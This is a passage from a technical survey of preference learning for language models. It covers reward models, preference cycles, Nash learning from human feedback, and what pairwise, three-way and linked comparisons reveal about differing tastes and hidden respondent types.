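| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is close to the helpful one on ordinary questions but still scores a quarter of the harmful replies above their alternatives. This is consistent with averaging over the two standards, although the Borda theorem doesn't strictly apply because people didn't compare all pairs equally often.

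A weaker version of the problem arises when qualities of the replies are correlated. In another experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, the true reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. When the two had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data, accuracy was 67.8% on similar test pairs but 59.7% on pairs where the correlation was negative. With uncorrelated training data, accuracy on the negatively correlated pairs was 64.5%. Unlimited data would still separate the two qualities here, so this is a problem of estimation, not identification.

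The most direct fix is to assign prompts to people at random, which makes the probability for each pair an average over the same population. Developers can also ask users to explain their choices, or record background information about them, and then compare people within similar groups. Even with random assignment, a single utility fitted to the averages still ranks the replies by Borda score.

### Cycles

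A majority of people can prefer A to B, a majority B to C, and a majority C to A, even when every person has a fixed ranking. For example, each majority is 60% if 80% of people are split evenly between the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, and the other 20% are split evenly between the reverse rankings C–B–A, A–C–B and B–A–C.

If the three probabilities are 0.7, no such population exists. The bound from the snack example rules it out. Written for a cycle, that bound is the triangle condition

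$$p_{AB} + p_{BC} + p_{CA} \le 2,$$

and three times 0.7 is 2.1. The condition also holds for every random utility model in which an option's utility doesn't depend on what it is up against, because each draw of the utilities amounts to a ranking. With up to five options, the condition on every triple is enough to guarantee that some population of rankings fits. With six or more, there are further conditions.

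When the condition fails, some people must judge an option differently depending on what it is compared with. They might compare A with B on accuracy, B with C on tone and C with A on length.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equally sampled pairs can't distinguish a preference cycle among three options from indifference. Suppose each option beats one rival with probability p and loses to the other with the same probability. Whether p is 0.6, 0.7 or, for people who are indifferent, 0.5, every option has a Borda score of 0.5, so the fitted utilities are equal and the model predicts 0.5 for every pair. The average training loss is also 0.693 in all three cases. An analyst would notice the cycle only by looking at the win rates for each pair or by fitting a more flexible model, which could reduce the loss to 0.673 when p is 0.6 and 0.611 when p is 0.7.

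Pukdee and colleagues confirmed this by adding cycles to their simulation with 16 items. The cycles shifted wins between pairs without changing any item's total. With 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the fitted utilities was about as small with the cycles (0.07) as without them (0.10). But the cycles raised the average error in the pair probabilities from 2.8 to 6.6 percentage points. With the cycles and only 128 comparisons, that error was 10.2 points. Much of the 6.6-point error would persist with unlimited data.

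### How often cycles occur

Recent counts of cycles come mostly from language models acting as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a data set of preferences between long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cyclic.

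But cyclic answers don't imply cyclic pair probabilities. If a judge obeys the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for three options, and answers each question once, the probability of a cyclic pattern is $0.73 \times 0.73 \times 0.12 + 0.27 \times 0.27 \times 0.88$, or about 13%. Rates like those of the three language models could therefore come from noise alone. An analyst would have to ask each question many times to rule this out.

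*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) estimates the probability of a cycle for 20 language models and finds that it is lower for more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 on questions from Quora. Some of the weaker models strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 on the Quora questions. On a set of work tasks it was −0.25, which was not statistically significant. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that cycles could arise as they do in the population of fixed rankings, because a model's answers mix several orderings that are each consistent.

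Cycles are easy to find when several criteria are treated as voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranked language models by measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, and counted each measure's ranking as a vote on every pair of models. In 51 of 57 exam subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a cycle. Because the search covered every set of three measures and one cycle was enough to count a subject, the result doesn't show what share of these sets produce cycles.

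None of these studies measures how often the majority preferences of human annotators form cycles. Whether individual people have intransitive preferences is a long-standing research question, according to Munos and colleagues.

### Keeping the pair probabilities

Instead of a model that gives each reply a reward, developers can train a preference model, which takes the prompt and both replies and returns the probability that a random person prefers one to the other. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it recovers the true probability for every pair that people compare, however rarely they compare it. With limited data, it will be more accurate for common pairs than for rare ones.

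A general preference model lies between the two, giving each reply several numbers instead of one. With two numbers per reply, the log odds that $y$ beats $y'$ can be $y_1 y'_2 - y_2 y'_1$, which is positive when the arrow $(y'_1, y'_2)$ is less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from the arrow $(y_1, y_2)$. If three replies have arrows of length 0.68 spaced 120 degrees apart, each reply beats the next one anticlockwise with probability 0.6. Increasing the length to 0.99 raises this probability to 0.7.

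Two numbers are not always enough. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested such models on groups of replies from UltraFeedback in which three replies form a cycle, each beating the next on a different quality. In some groups, a fourth reply beats all three. The models learned which reply was dominant before they learned the cycle, but the version with two numbers never captured the cycle. In the groups with a dominant reply, this is because an arrow can beat three others only if they all lie within half a turn on one side of it, while a cycle needs them spread around the full circle. A method that models the transitive and cyclic parts separately learned the dominant reply faster and reached a higher final accuracy.

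A preference model doesn't say which reply is best, so the developer needs another rule for training the language model. Nash learning from human feedback uses a game. Two players each choose a policy, the policies each write a reply, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer that player's reply. The developer looks for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \mathcal P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

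which wins at least half the time on average against every rival policy. This is the Nash equilibrium of the game, and it coincides with the maximal lottery from the previous section. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it a von Neumann winner.

For the three-option cycles at 0.6 or 0.7, the equilibrium gives each option a probability of one third. In the 51–49 population, it always picks A because A beats both rivals, while the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, so the choice of method determines which reply users see. Majority margins don't directly measure how much people gain or lose, and a later section compares how much average utility each rule can lose.

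Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash solution suits diverse populations better. In their example, three types of people create a cycle among three replies. If one type makes up 31.3% of the population and the other two 34.3% each, a single reply has the highest fitted reward, and a policy that maximises reward always writes it. The Nash solution instead uses the replies 34.3%, 34.3% and 31.3% of the time. A small change in the population can make the reward-maximising policy switch to another reply, but it changes the Nash solution only slightly.

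But the contrast is smaller in practice, because developers penalise departures from the reference model. The fitted rewards in this example are only 0.02, 0 and −0.02. With $\lambda = 1$ and a reference model that writes all three replies equally often, the trained policy would also write each about a third of the time. The equilibrium also isn't always stable. In the 51–49 population, it switches from always A to always B if slightly more than 1% of people switch from preferring A to preferring B.

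Nash learning normally includes a similar penalty, with strength $\tau$. The equilibrium is then unique and satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(\mathcal P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau\big).$$

This has the same form as the solution for reward training, except that the reward is now the probability of beating the policy itself. With equal reference probabilities and $\tau = 0.01$, the policy for the 51–49 population produces A 73% of the time, B 27% and C almost never. With $\tau = 0.1$, the figures are 47%, 50% and 3%. The stronger penalty keeps some probability on C, which helps B because B does better than A against C.

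Nash-MD finds this equilibrium in small steps, each of which blends the current policy with the reference model and then raises the probability of replies that tend to beat the blend. Munos and colleagues prove that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of steps. Because the current policy converges, developers don't have to store and average earlier versions, as they do with some older methods. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same game to diffusion models.

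Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and used PaLM 2, a large language model, to compare the summaries. The best Nash-MD version won 60% of comparisons against a standard reward-trained model, while a version trained only against the fixed starting model won 15%. Munos and colleagues caution that this isn't a fair comparison of the two approaches, because one relies on a preference model and the other on a reward model, and the quality of each affects the outcome.

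## What anonymous comparisons reveal about disagreement between people

A preference model can reproduce every pair probability exactly without showing how the people who made the comparisons differ. In anonymous data, a 73% probability of choosing A can result from a mild preference that everyone shares, or from a large group and a smaller one with opposite tastes. A developer needs to know that the smaller group exists before trying to serve it.

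One way to describe disagreement is to assume that each person has a fixed ranking of the options and ask what share of the population holds each ranking. Three options have six possible rankings. The six shares sum to one, so five are free, but pairwise comparisons give only three probabilities. With $n$ options there are $n! - 1$ free shares and $n(n-1)/2$ pair probabilities.

| Options | Free ranking shares | Pair probabilities |
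|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 23 | 6 |
| 10 | 3,628,799 | 45 |

The snack data from an earlier section illustrate this gap. The first population below is the one given earlier, and the second produces the same three pair probabilities (84% for KitKat over M&M's, 58% for M&M's over Fruit Snacks and 61% for KitKat over Fruit Snacks).

| Ranking | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
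| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% | 42% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% | 3% |
| M&M's, KitKat, Fruit Snacks | 0% | 16% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% | 39% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% | 0% |

In the first population, 16% of people like KitKat least, and in the second nobody does. Any mixture of the two also fits the pairwise data, so the data are consistent with any share from 0% to 16%.

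Asking people to pick from all three snacks would distinguish the two populations, because KitKat would get 61% in the first and 45% in the second. The analyst could then work out each ranking's share by subtraction. Anyone who prefers KitKat to Fruit Snacks but doesn't pick KitKat from all three must rank M&M's first and KitKat second. In the second population, 61% prefer KitKat to Fruit Snacks and 45% pick KitKat from all three, so 16% have this ranking.

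### Two opposite camps

Anonymous pairwise comparisons can fail to distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives an example in which half of the population has certain tastes and the other half has exactly the opposite tastes. Suppose the first half values a detailed reply 2 more than a short one, and the second half values it 2 less. With $\beta = 1$, the first half picks the detailed reply 88% of the time and the second half 12%, which averages to 50%. Every other pair also averages to 50%, because $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$. A population of indifferent people who choose at random would produce the same 50% on every pair.

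The Bradley–Terry model fits both populations perfectly by giving every option the same utility, so the product rule holds in both. If each person obeys the Bradley–Terry model, a violation of the rule shows that people differ. But the rule can hold even in a completely divided population, as the example of the opposite camps shows.

A reward model trained on either population would score detailed and short replies equally, so further training with it would not change the language model's mix of the two. That does no harm if the users are indifferent, but if they belong to opposite camps, many keep getting the kind of reply they dislike. Asking each user which kind they want would then make almost everyone better off.

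If each person picks the option they prefer at least half the time, a lopsided result limits how many people can prefer the losing option. When A wins 95% of the time, at most 10% of people can prefer B, because they would choose B at least half the time and B wins only 5% of the time. When A wins 75% of the time, up to 50% could prefer B, and an even split sets no limit. But we can't conclude from any of these figures that anyone prefers B, because everybody might prefer A and sometimes choose B by mistake.

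### Why opposite tastes cancel

Exact mirror images are unlikely in a real population, so the two camps may look like a special case. However, the same cancellation affects every population in which some people have opposite tastes. Suppose an option's utility is a weighted sum of its features, such as length, politeness and technical detail, and each person has their own list of weights $b$. Let $d$ be the difference between the features of A and B, and let $f(b)$ be the density of the weights in the population. The pair probability is then

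$$p_{AB} = \int \sigma(b \cdot d)\, f(b)\, db.$$

The function $\sigma(z) - \tfrac12$ is odd, meaning that it changes sign when $z$ does. Any density is the sum of a symmetric part $f^+(b) = \tfrac12[f(b) + f(-b)]$ and an asymmetric part $f^-(b) = \tfrac12[f(b) - f(-b)]$. The integral of an odd function times a symmetric one is zero, so

$$p_{AB} = \tfrac12 + \int \big[\sigma(b \cdot d) - \tfrac12\big]\, f^-(b)\, db.$$

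Only the asymmetric part affects the pair probabilities. The argument also works for any link that comes from symmetric noise, such as the normal link.

For example, suppose 70% of people have weights $b$ and 30% have weights $-b$. For a pair with $b \cdot d = 2$, option A wins $0.7 \times 0.88 + 0.3 \times 0.12 = 65\%$ of the time. If instead 40% of people have weights $b$ and 60% are indifferent, A also wins $0.4 \times 0.88 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 65\%$ of the time, and the two populations produce the same win rates on every other pair. With enough variety in the pairs, the analyst learns that people with weights $b$ outnumber people with weights $-b$ by 40% of the population, but the share with weights $b$ could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

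Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, reach the same conclusion without assuming a logistic link. In their model, a person says yes to a question if a weighted sum is positive, and one of the weights includes the noise. Only the sign of the sum matters, so they scale every person's weights to length one. The population is then a distribution over the surface of a sphere, and the probability of a yes is the share of people in one hemisphere. If we add equal numbers of people at two opposite points, every hemisphere gains exactly one of the two groups, so we cannot tell from the answers to any question whether those people are there.

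The density $f$ can be identified if all the weights lie within some hemisphere, so that no two people have exactly opposite weights. This holds if one of the weights has the same sign for everyone, as when all buyers prefer a lower price. Then $f(-b)$ is zero at any $b$ that people hold, so the difference $f(b) - f(-b)$ equals the density $f(b)$.

The data can refute the assumption that nobody has a mirror image. If it were true, the positive values of $f(b) - f(-b)$ would add up to 1, but in the example with 70% and 30% they add up to only 0.4. The remaining 60% of the population could have any tastes that cancel out.

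An analyst can use the restriction by paying respondents, because everyone prefers more money. Suppose half of them would give up up to \$2 to get the detailed reply, and the other half would give up the same amount to get the short one. Without payment, the replies tie. If choosing the short reply earns \$1, half of the respondents still choose the detailed one, whereas people who hardly cared would nearly all take the dollar. At \$3, everyone takes the short reply. By varying the amount and which reply earns it, the analyst can estimate how strongly different people prefer one reply to the other, in dollars, though any noise in their choices blurs the estimate.

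Gautier and Kitamura's method also requires questions that cover every combination of feature values, however extreme. That rules out yes-or-no features and features with a limited range. Even when both conditions hold, estimation is hard because very different populations can produce almost the same choice probabilities, so small sampling errors can greatly change the estimate. Gautier and Kitamura smooth the estimate to reduce this sensitivity.

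### Correlated utilities

Another approach is to restrict the shape of the distribution. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues assume that the utilities of the options follow a joint normal distribution across the population, with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$. A positive covariance means that people who like one option more than average tend to like the other more as well. As in the probit model, the pair probability is

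$$p_{ij} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{s_{ij}}\right), \qquad s_{ij}^2 = \Sigma_{ii} + \Sigma_{jj} - 2\Sigma_{ij}.$$

Each pair's win rate identifies only the average difference divided by its standard deviation. If A beats B 69% of the time, that ratio is 0.5. The average difference could be 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, or 2 with a standard deviation of 4. For a single pair, these cases differ only in the choice of units. But once one pair has set the unit, the analyst can't tell whether another pair has a small difference that most people share or a large average difference with a lot of disagreement.

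After we fix the zero and unit of the utility scale, the model has $n - 2$ more unknowns than there are pair probabilities. With three options, there are four unknowns and three probabilities, and with ten there are 53 and 45. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances fit the pair probabilities equally well. In the worst case, all the means are equal, and each option wins half its comparisons against any other, whatever the covariances are.

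Best-of-three choices can break such ties. Suppose A, B and C have equal means and variances. If the utilities are independent, each option gets a third of the choices from the full menu. If B and C have a correlation of 0.9 and A is independent of both, A gets 45% and the others 27.5% each, much as the car did better than either of the two buses. The calculation also works in reverse. When all the means are equal,

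$$P(A \mid \{A,B,C\}) = \frac14 + \frac{\arcsin r}{2\pi},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between A's lead over B and A's lead over C. A share of 45% gives $r = 0.95$.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that this approach works whatever the mean utilities are. Only differences in utility matter, so with three options each person can be represented as a point in a plane. Each pair of options is tied along a line, and the three lines cross at a single point, dividing the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. The population has a bell-shaped distribution over the plane. The probability that one option is preferred to another is the share of the population on one side of a line, and a ranking's share is the part of the population in its slice.

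The analyst can stretch the plane until the cloud is round. Each pair probability then gives the distance from the centre of the cloud to one of the lines, but the angles between the lines are still unknown. With the distances fixed, the share of the cloud in a slice grows steadily with the slice's angle, so the ranking shares determine the angles. Because A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, the angles determine the relative spreads of the three leads. For longer lists, the analyst repeats this for overlapping triples. A and B appear together in both A–B–C and A–B–D, so the spread of A's lead over B puts the two triples on a common scale.

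The proof uses ranking shares, which the analyst can calculate from pairwise and best-of-three choices by the same subtraction as in the snack example. With three options, best-of-three choices alone are not enough, because they supply only two independent numbers for four unknowns. The pairwise choices add three more, which leaves one number to test whether the normal distribution fits.

The result still requires a normalisation, because adding the same random amount to all of a person's utilities never changes a choice. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues measure each utility relative to the person's average over the list. Under this convention, each pair among three unrelated options with equal variances has a correlation of −0.5, so a negative correlation doesn't necessarily mean that people who like one option dislike the other.

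### How many three-way answers it takes

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give a method that estimates every mean and covariance to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, if the number of three-way rankings is at least

$$N = C\, n^2\, \varepsilon^{-2}\, \gamma^{-24}\, \log(n/\delta)\, \log^6\!\big(n/(\gamma\varepsilon)\big).$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how common each ranking of any three options is. They prove that no method can have a much better dependence on $n$ and $\varepsilon$, because the number of answers that include each pair of options must be on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs, so reaching an error of 0.05 takes hundreds of thousands of answers, up to a constant factor. The Bradley–Terry model needs far fewer because it has no covariances to estimate.

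The required sample depends far more steeply on $\gamma$. If the rarest ranking becomes half as common, the required sample grows by a factor of about 17 million. This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical populations may need far smaller samples, but it suggests that the method works best when no option is clearly better or worse than the rest.

In simulations, each model predicted which of two options a person would prefer, given that person's ranking of four others. The table shows the median accuracy.

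| Simulated population | Logit | Normal model, from pairs | Normal model, from three-way choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal means, covariances of plus or minus one | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Equal means, random covariances | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Random means, no correlation | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Random means, random covariances | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Random means, covariances of plus or minus one | 79% | 95% | 95% |

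With equal means, the model trained on pairs does no better than guessing, as the theory predicts. It also estimates nonzero correlations where there are none, and where correlations exist, its estimates can depend on the starting values used in training. With unequal means, it does much better and in one case matches the model trained on three-way choices. The pairs then provide a lot of information about the covariances, falling only $n - 2$ numbers short of determining them.

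The gains on real data were smaller. On a set of sushi rankings in which every person ranked every item, the normal model reached 68% with three-way choices and 65% with pairs, while the logit model reached 66%. On popular Netflix films, the normal model reached 61% with three-way choices and 56% with pairs, while the logit model reached 61%. Estimating correlations from pairs made the normal model less accurate than the logit model, which has no correlations. Three-way choices removed that loss but gave little or no improvement over the logit model. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to strong differences in average popularity in these data.

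Correlations matter more when someone has to choose a set of options. The researchers used each model to find the best sushi menu of a given size. For a menu of two, the logit model selected fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, the two items with the highest average utility. The normal model trained on three-way choices replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides people sharply and appeals to many who don't care for tuna. With menus of two or three items, more people found their favourite on this model's menu. The normal model trained on pairs selected eel and fatty tuna for the two-item menu.

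### Three-way choices without the normal distribution

Three-way choices can also reveal the distribution of tastes when its shape is unknown, if something is known about the noise. In the random coefficients logit model, each person chooses by the softmax formula. Utilities are weighted sums of features, and the weights can vary between people in any way. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove that choices in this model determine the whole distribution of weights.

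A case with one feature, say length, shows why a third option helps. Suppose one option has an amount $x$ of the feature and its rivals have none, and write $\mathbb{E}$ for the population average. With one rival, the probability of choosing the first option is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(bx)\big] = \frac12 + \frac{x}{4}\,\mathbb{E}[b] - \frac{x^3}{48}\,\mathbb{E}[b^3] + \dots$$

With two rivals, it is

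$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{e^{bx}}{e^{bx} + 2}\right] = \frac13 + \frac{2x}{9}\,\mathbb{E}[b] + \frac{x^2}{27}\,\mathbb{E}[b^2] + \dots$$

The analyst can recover these averages one after another by varying $x$ near zero. Pairs give only the averages of odd powers of $b$, which are zero for any distribution symmetric around zero. The second formula also contains the average of $b^2$, which measures how strongly people feel in either direction.

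In the example with opposite camps, $b$ is 2 for half of the people and −2 for the rest. When offered one detailed reply and two short ones, the first camp picks the detailed reply 79% of the time and the second camp picks it 6% of the time, for an average of 43%. Indifferent people would pick it 33% of the time. A few hundred answers would be enough to distinguish the divided population from an indifferent one.

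Determining the whole distribution of weights requires the further conditions of the theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues restate for language-model data. There must be at least three options, and extreme weights must be rare enough for the averages of the powers of $b$ to determine the distribution, as they do for the normal, uniform and exponential distributions. The features of every option must be able to vary freely in a small region around zero. People's weights must also be unrelated to the features of the options they see. This last condition fails if experts write their own specialised prompts.

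Fox and colleagues' condition on features is milder than Gautier and Kitamura's, because it requires only small variations and no extreme values. But many features of text are discrete and can't vary by small amounts. If the only feature is whether a reply cites a source, menus of up to three replies allow only three informative comparisons: one reply with a source against one without, one with against two without, and two with against one without. The three resulting choice probabilities can't determine an unrestricted distribution of weights.

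The theorem also assumes unlimited data. According to *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016), identification of the distribution function and its quantiles in this model is necessarily irregular. The data can therefore determine in principle what share of people dislike long replies, for example, and consistent estimators exist, but the error of an estimate doesn't shrink at the usual rate, in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

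Chidambaram and colleagues tested the value of a third option on simulated users with three personalities, each a set of weights on five traits. Each user chose once, picking the phrase that suited them best from options such as "act wild and crazy". Two of the personalities were exact opposites, and each made up 30% of the users. In pairwise comparisons, this population looks the same as one in which 40% of users have the third personality and 60% are indifferent. Their method, explained in the next section, sorts users into hidden types and trains a language model for each type. The table shows how often the models' choices matched those of users with each personality.

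| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Hidden types, from pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Hidden types, from three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved results for the two opposed personalities, but models trained with the true labels still did better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of identification, because a choice among three phrases also carries more information than a choice between two. Each personality's score comes from whichever trained model suited it best, so a score slightly above 50% may be luck.

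### What choices from every menu leave open

The normal model and the random coefficients logit both restrict how people can differ. Without such a restriction, three-way choices identify the share of people with each ranking only if there are three options in total. In that case there are five free choice probabilities, three from the pairs and two from the full menu, which matches the five free shares. With four options, all the menus together give only 17 free probabilities to determine 23 free shares, and with ten options they give 4,097 to determine more than 3.6 million.

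In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that if we know how often people choose each option from every menu, we can calculate, for any option and any group of rivals, the share of people who rank exactly that group above the option. These frequencies don't always determine which orderings of the group occur with which orderings of the options below it.

An example from Peter Fishburn (1998) illustrates the gap. Suppose A is an excellent formal reply, B an excellent casual one, C a poor formal one, and D a poor casual one.

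| Population | Half of the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent taste in tone | A–B–C–D | B–A–D–C |
| Reversed taste in tone | A–B–D–C | B–A–C–D |

In both populations, A and B each get half of the choices from any menu that contains both. If a menu contains only one of them, everyone picks that one. If only C and D are available, each gets half of the choices. The two populations therefore produce the same choice shares on every menu. But someone who chooses A over B always chooses C over D in the first population and D over C in the second.

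Where the data don't settle the question, the models from earlier in this section lead to different conclusions. If utility is a weighted sum of quality and tone, anyone who likes a formal tone in excellent replies must like it in poor ones too, so the analyst concludes that tastes are consistent. If utilities are jointly normal and the fit has a single best solution, the fitted correlation between a person's preference for A over B and their preference for C over D is zero. This is because swapping the names of C and D turns one population into the other without changing any choice probability, so the swap must leave that solution unchanged.

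The analyst could resolve the question by collecting complete rankings, or by asking the same person both questions and recording who answered. Linked answers to those two pairs would be enough to tell the two populations in the example apart. With ten options, unlimited complete rankings would determine all 3,628,799 shares, but most of the possible rankings would never appear in any realistic sample, so the analyst would still need a model that limits how people can differ.

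## Recovering a small number of hidden respondent types

One way to limit how people can differ is to assume that they fall into a few types, and that everyone of the same type has the same utilities. Suppose there are $K$ types, each following its own Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$, and type $k$ makes up a share $s_k$ of the population. The pair probabilities are then

$$p_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\,\sigma\big(u_i^{(k)} - u_j^{(k)}\big).$$

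The analyst doesn't observe anyone's type and has to infer the shares and every type's utilities from these probabilities. With $n$ options, each type has $n-1$ free utilities. The shares add $K-1$ unknowns, which makes $Kn-1$ in total.

| Options | Pair probabilities | Unknowns with two types | Unknowns with three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 | 17 |
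| 7 | 21 | 13 | 20 |

With four options and two types, there is one more unknown than equations, so infinitely many populations typically fit the same data. Five options give enough equations, but this doesn't prove identification, because some equations may be redundant or the system may have several separate solutions.

### Two types and five options

*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that if there are two types, anonymous comparisons of all pairs among five or more options generically identify both sets of utilities and the types' shares. Which type is called type 1 remains arbitrary.

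To see how the proof works, write $x_i$ for one type's weights $e^{u_i}$, $y_i$ for the other's, and $s$ for the share of the type with weights $x_i$. Each pair gives an equation

$$s\,\frac{x_i}{x_i+x_j} + (1-s)\,\frac{y_i}{y_i+y_j} = p_{ij}.$$

Multiplying out the denominators turns the ten equations for five options into polynomial equations. If such a system has finitely many solutions for typical coefficients, the number of solutions (including complex ones) is the same for almost all coefficients, so counting them in one suitable example is enough. Zhang and colleagues chose a population in which 30% of people have the weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the rest have 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2. Algebra software found exactly two solutions, the true one and the same one with the types' labels swapped. Every population with two distinct types has at least two such solutions, so almost all of these populations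 have no others.

The example has to be suitable because solutions can disappear at special coefficients. The equation $x(1-tx)=0$ has the solutions 0 and $1/t$, but the second goes to infinity as $t$ approaches 0, so checking only $t=0$ would give the wrong count for every other $t$. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the system in a standard form, called a Gröbner basis, whose coefficients show which examples are unsafe. They then add further options one at a time, using linear equations to find each new option's two weights from the weights already known.

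Reward-model data rarely meet the theorem's conditions, because developers seldom have comparisons for all ten pairs among five replies to the same prompt. Even with all ten pairs for each of two prompts, they might not be able to match the types across prompts. They can match the types by size if the shares are 70% and 30%, but not if both shares are 50% and they have only anonymous comparisons within each prompt.

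### Populations that the theorem leaves out

Two equal camps with exactly opposite tastes produce 50% on every pair, as the last section showed, so pairwise comparisons can't identify them, however many options there are. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such populations belong to the set of measure zero that it excludes. With five options, a general two-type population has nine free parameters, but one with exactly opposite camps has only five (four utilities and a share).

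The shares needn't be equal. The last section's 70–30 split between opposite tastes had the same win rates as a population in which 60% were indifferent. Both populations have two types, so knowing the number of types doesn't help tell them apart.

Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that such special cases don't occur in practice. But nearly opposite tastes cause almost the same problem. Suppose half of the people value A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and the other half value them at −1.8, −1 and 0. A then beats B 52.1% of the time, B ties with C, and A beats C 51.1% of the time. The log odds around the cycle sum to 0.037 instead of zero. An analyst would need about 35,000 answers per pair for this sum to reach two standard errors. That result would only show that people differ, and estimating the two types would take even more data.

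The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows there are two types. Suppose 40% of people have one set of utilities, 30% have another, and the remaining 30% have the exact opposite of the second set. The last two groups' choices average to 50–50 on every pair, so a two-type model fits perfectly by wrongly describing those 60% of people as indifferent. With five options, there is one more pair probability than there are unknowns, so the data can sometimes reject the two-type model, but they wouldn't in this example.

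### More types and richer answers

When there are $K \ge 3$ types, counting the unknowns shows that at least $2K+1$ options are needed, but not that this many is enough. Fang and colleagues report that many questions about identifying such mixtures are still open.

Larger menus make it easier to identify two types. Zhang and colleagues show that choices from menus of three, without any pairwise choices, generically identify two types if there are at least four options. According to Tang's *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020), Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins proved a stronger result in 2018 for two types of equal size. In that case, choices from menus of two and three always determine both types if there are at least three options.

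Their result therefore covers populations split between two groups with opposite preferences. Suppose half of the people value A, B and C at 2, 2 and 0, and the other half at −2, −2 and 0. In a second population, half value them at 2, −2 and 0, and the other half at −2, 2 and 0. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both populations, but when people choose among all three options, C gets 43% of the choices in the first population and 12% in the second. Tang extends the result to groups with unequal shares, except for a negligible set of populations. The extension also holds when the shares are unknown, but Tang says it isn't clear how to estimate them efficiently from a sample.

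Analysts can identify more types with complete rankings. In the ranking version of the model, each type follows the Plackett–Luce formula from earlier sections. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that rankings of four or more options identify two types without exceptions. They also prove generic identification of up to two types with six options, six with eight, and 24 with ten.

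They also prove that some populations of $K$ types are not identified if there are at most $2K-1$ options. Identification fails when every type considers all the options but one equally good, and the types differ only in how much they like the remaining option. Only that option's position in the rankings is then informative. With $n \le 2K-1$ options, the frequencies of its positions supply $n-1$ free numbers, which is fewer than the $2K-1$ unknowns (one utility for each type and $K-1$ shares).

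Zhao and colleagues apply this to a 2008 study in which Gormley and Murphy fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five options in an Irish election. Five options have 119 free ranking probabilities, far more than the model's 19 unknowns. But identifying four types without exceptions requires at least eight options, and the theorem on generic identification applies only to six or more. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the rankings equally well, although Zhao and colleagues don't show that one does.

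According to Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, two types are identified without exceptions even if nobody ranks every option, as long as people rank the options within sets of four or choose their favourite from menus of two, three and four.

### Linking a person's answers

A ranking contains several answers from the same person, and pairwise comparisons can provide similar information if the analyst records who gave each one. Suppose there are two equal camps with opposite tastes, and people answer according to their camp's taste 90% of the time. We ask everyone two similar questions, such as whether they prefer the detailed or the short reply to two different prompts. We expect an even split on each question, but a person's two answers match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, compared with 0.50 if everyone were indifferent.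 With 100 people, this difference is more than six standard errors.

Three linked answers per person are enough to recover the camps completely. Let $\pi$ be the share of one type, and let $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ be the differences between the two types' probabilities of choosing the detailed reply in the three questions. If answers are independent within each type, the covariance between two answers is

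$$c_{12} = \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_1\Delta_2,$$

and similarly for the other two pairs of questions. Write $c_{123}$ for the average product of all three answers' deviations from their means. It equals $\pi(1-\pi)(1-2\pi)\Delta_1\Delta_2\Delta_3$, so

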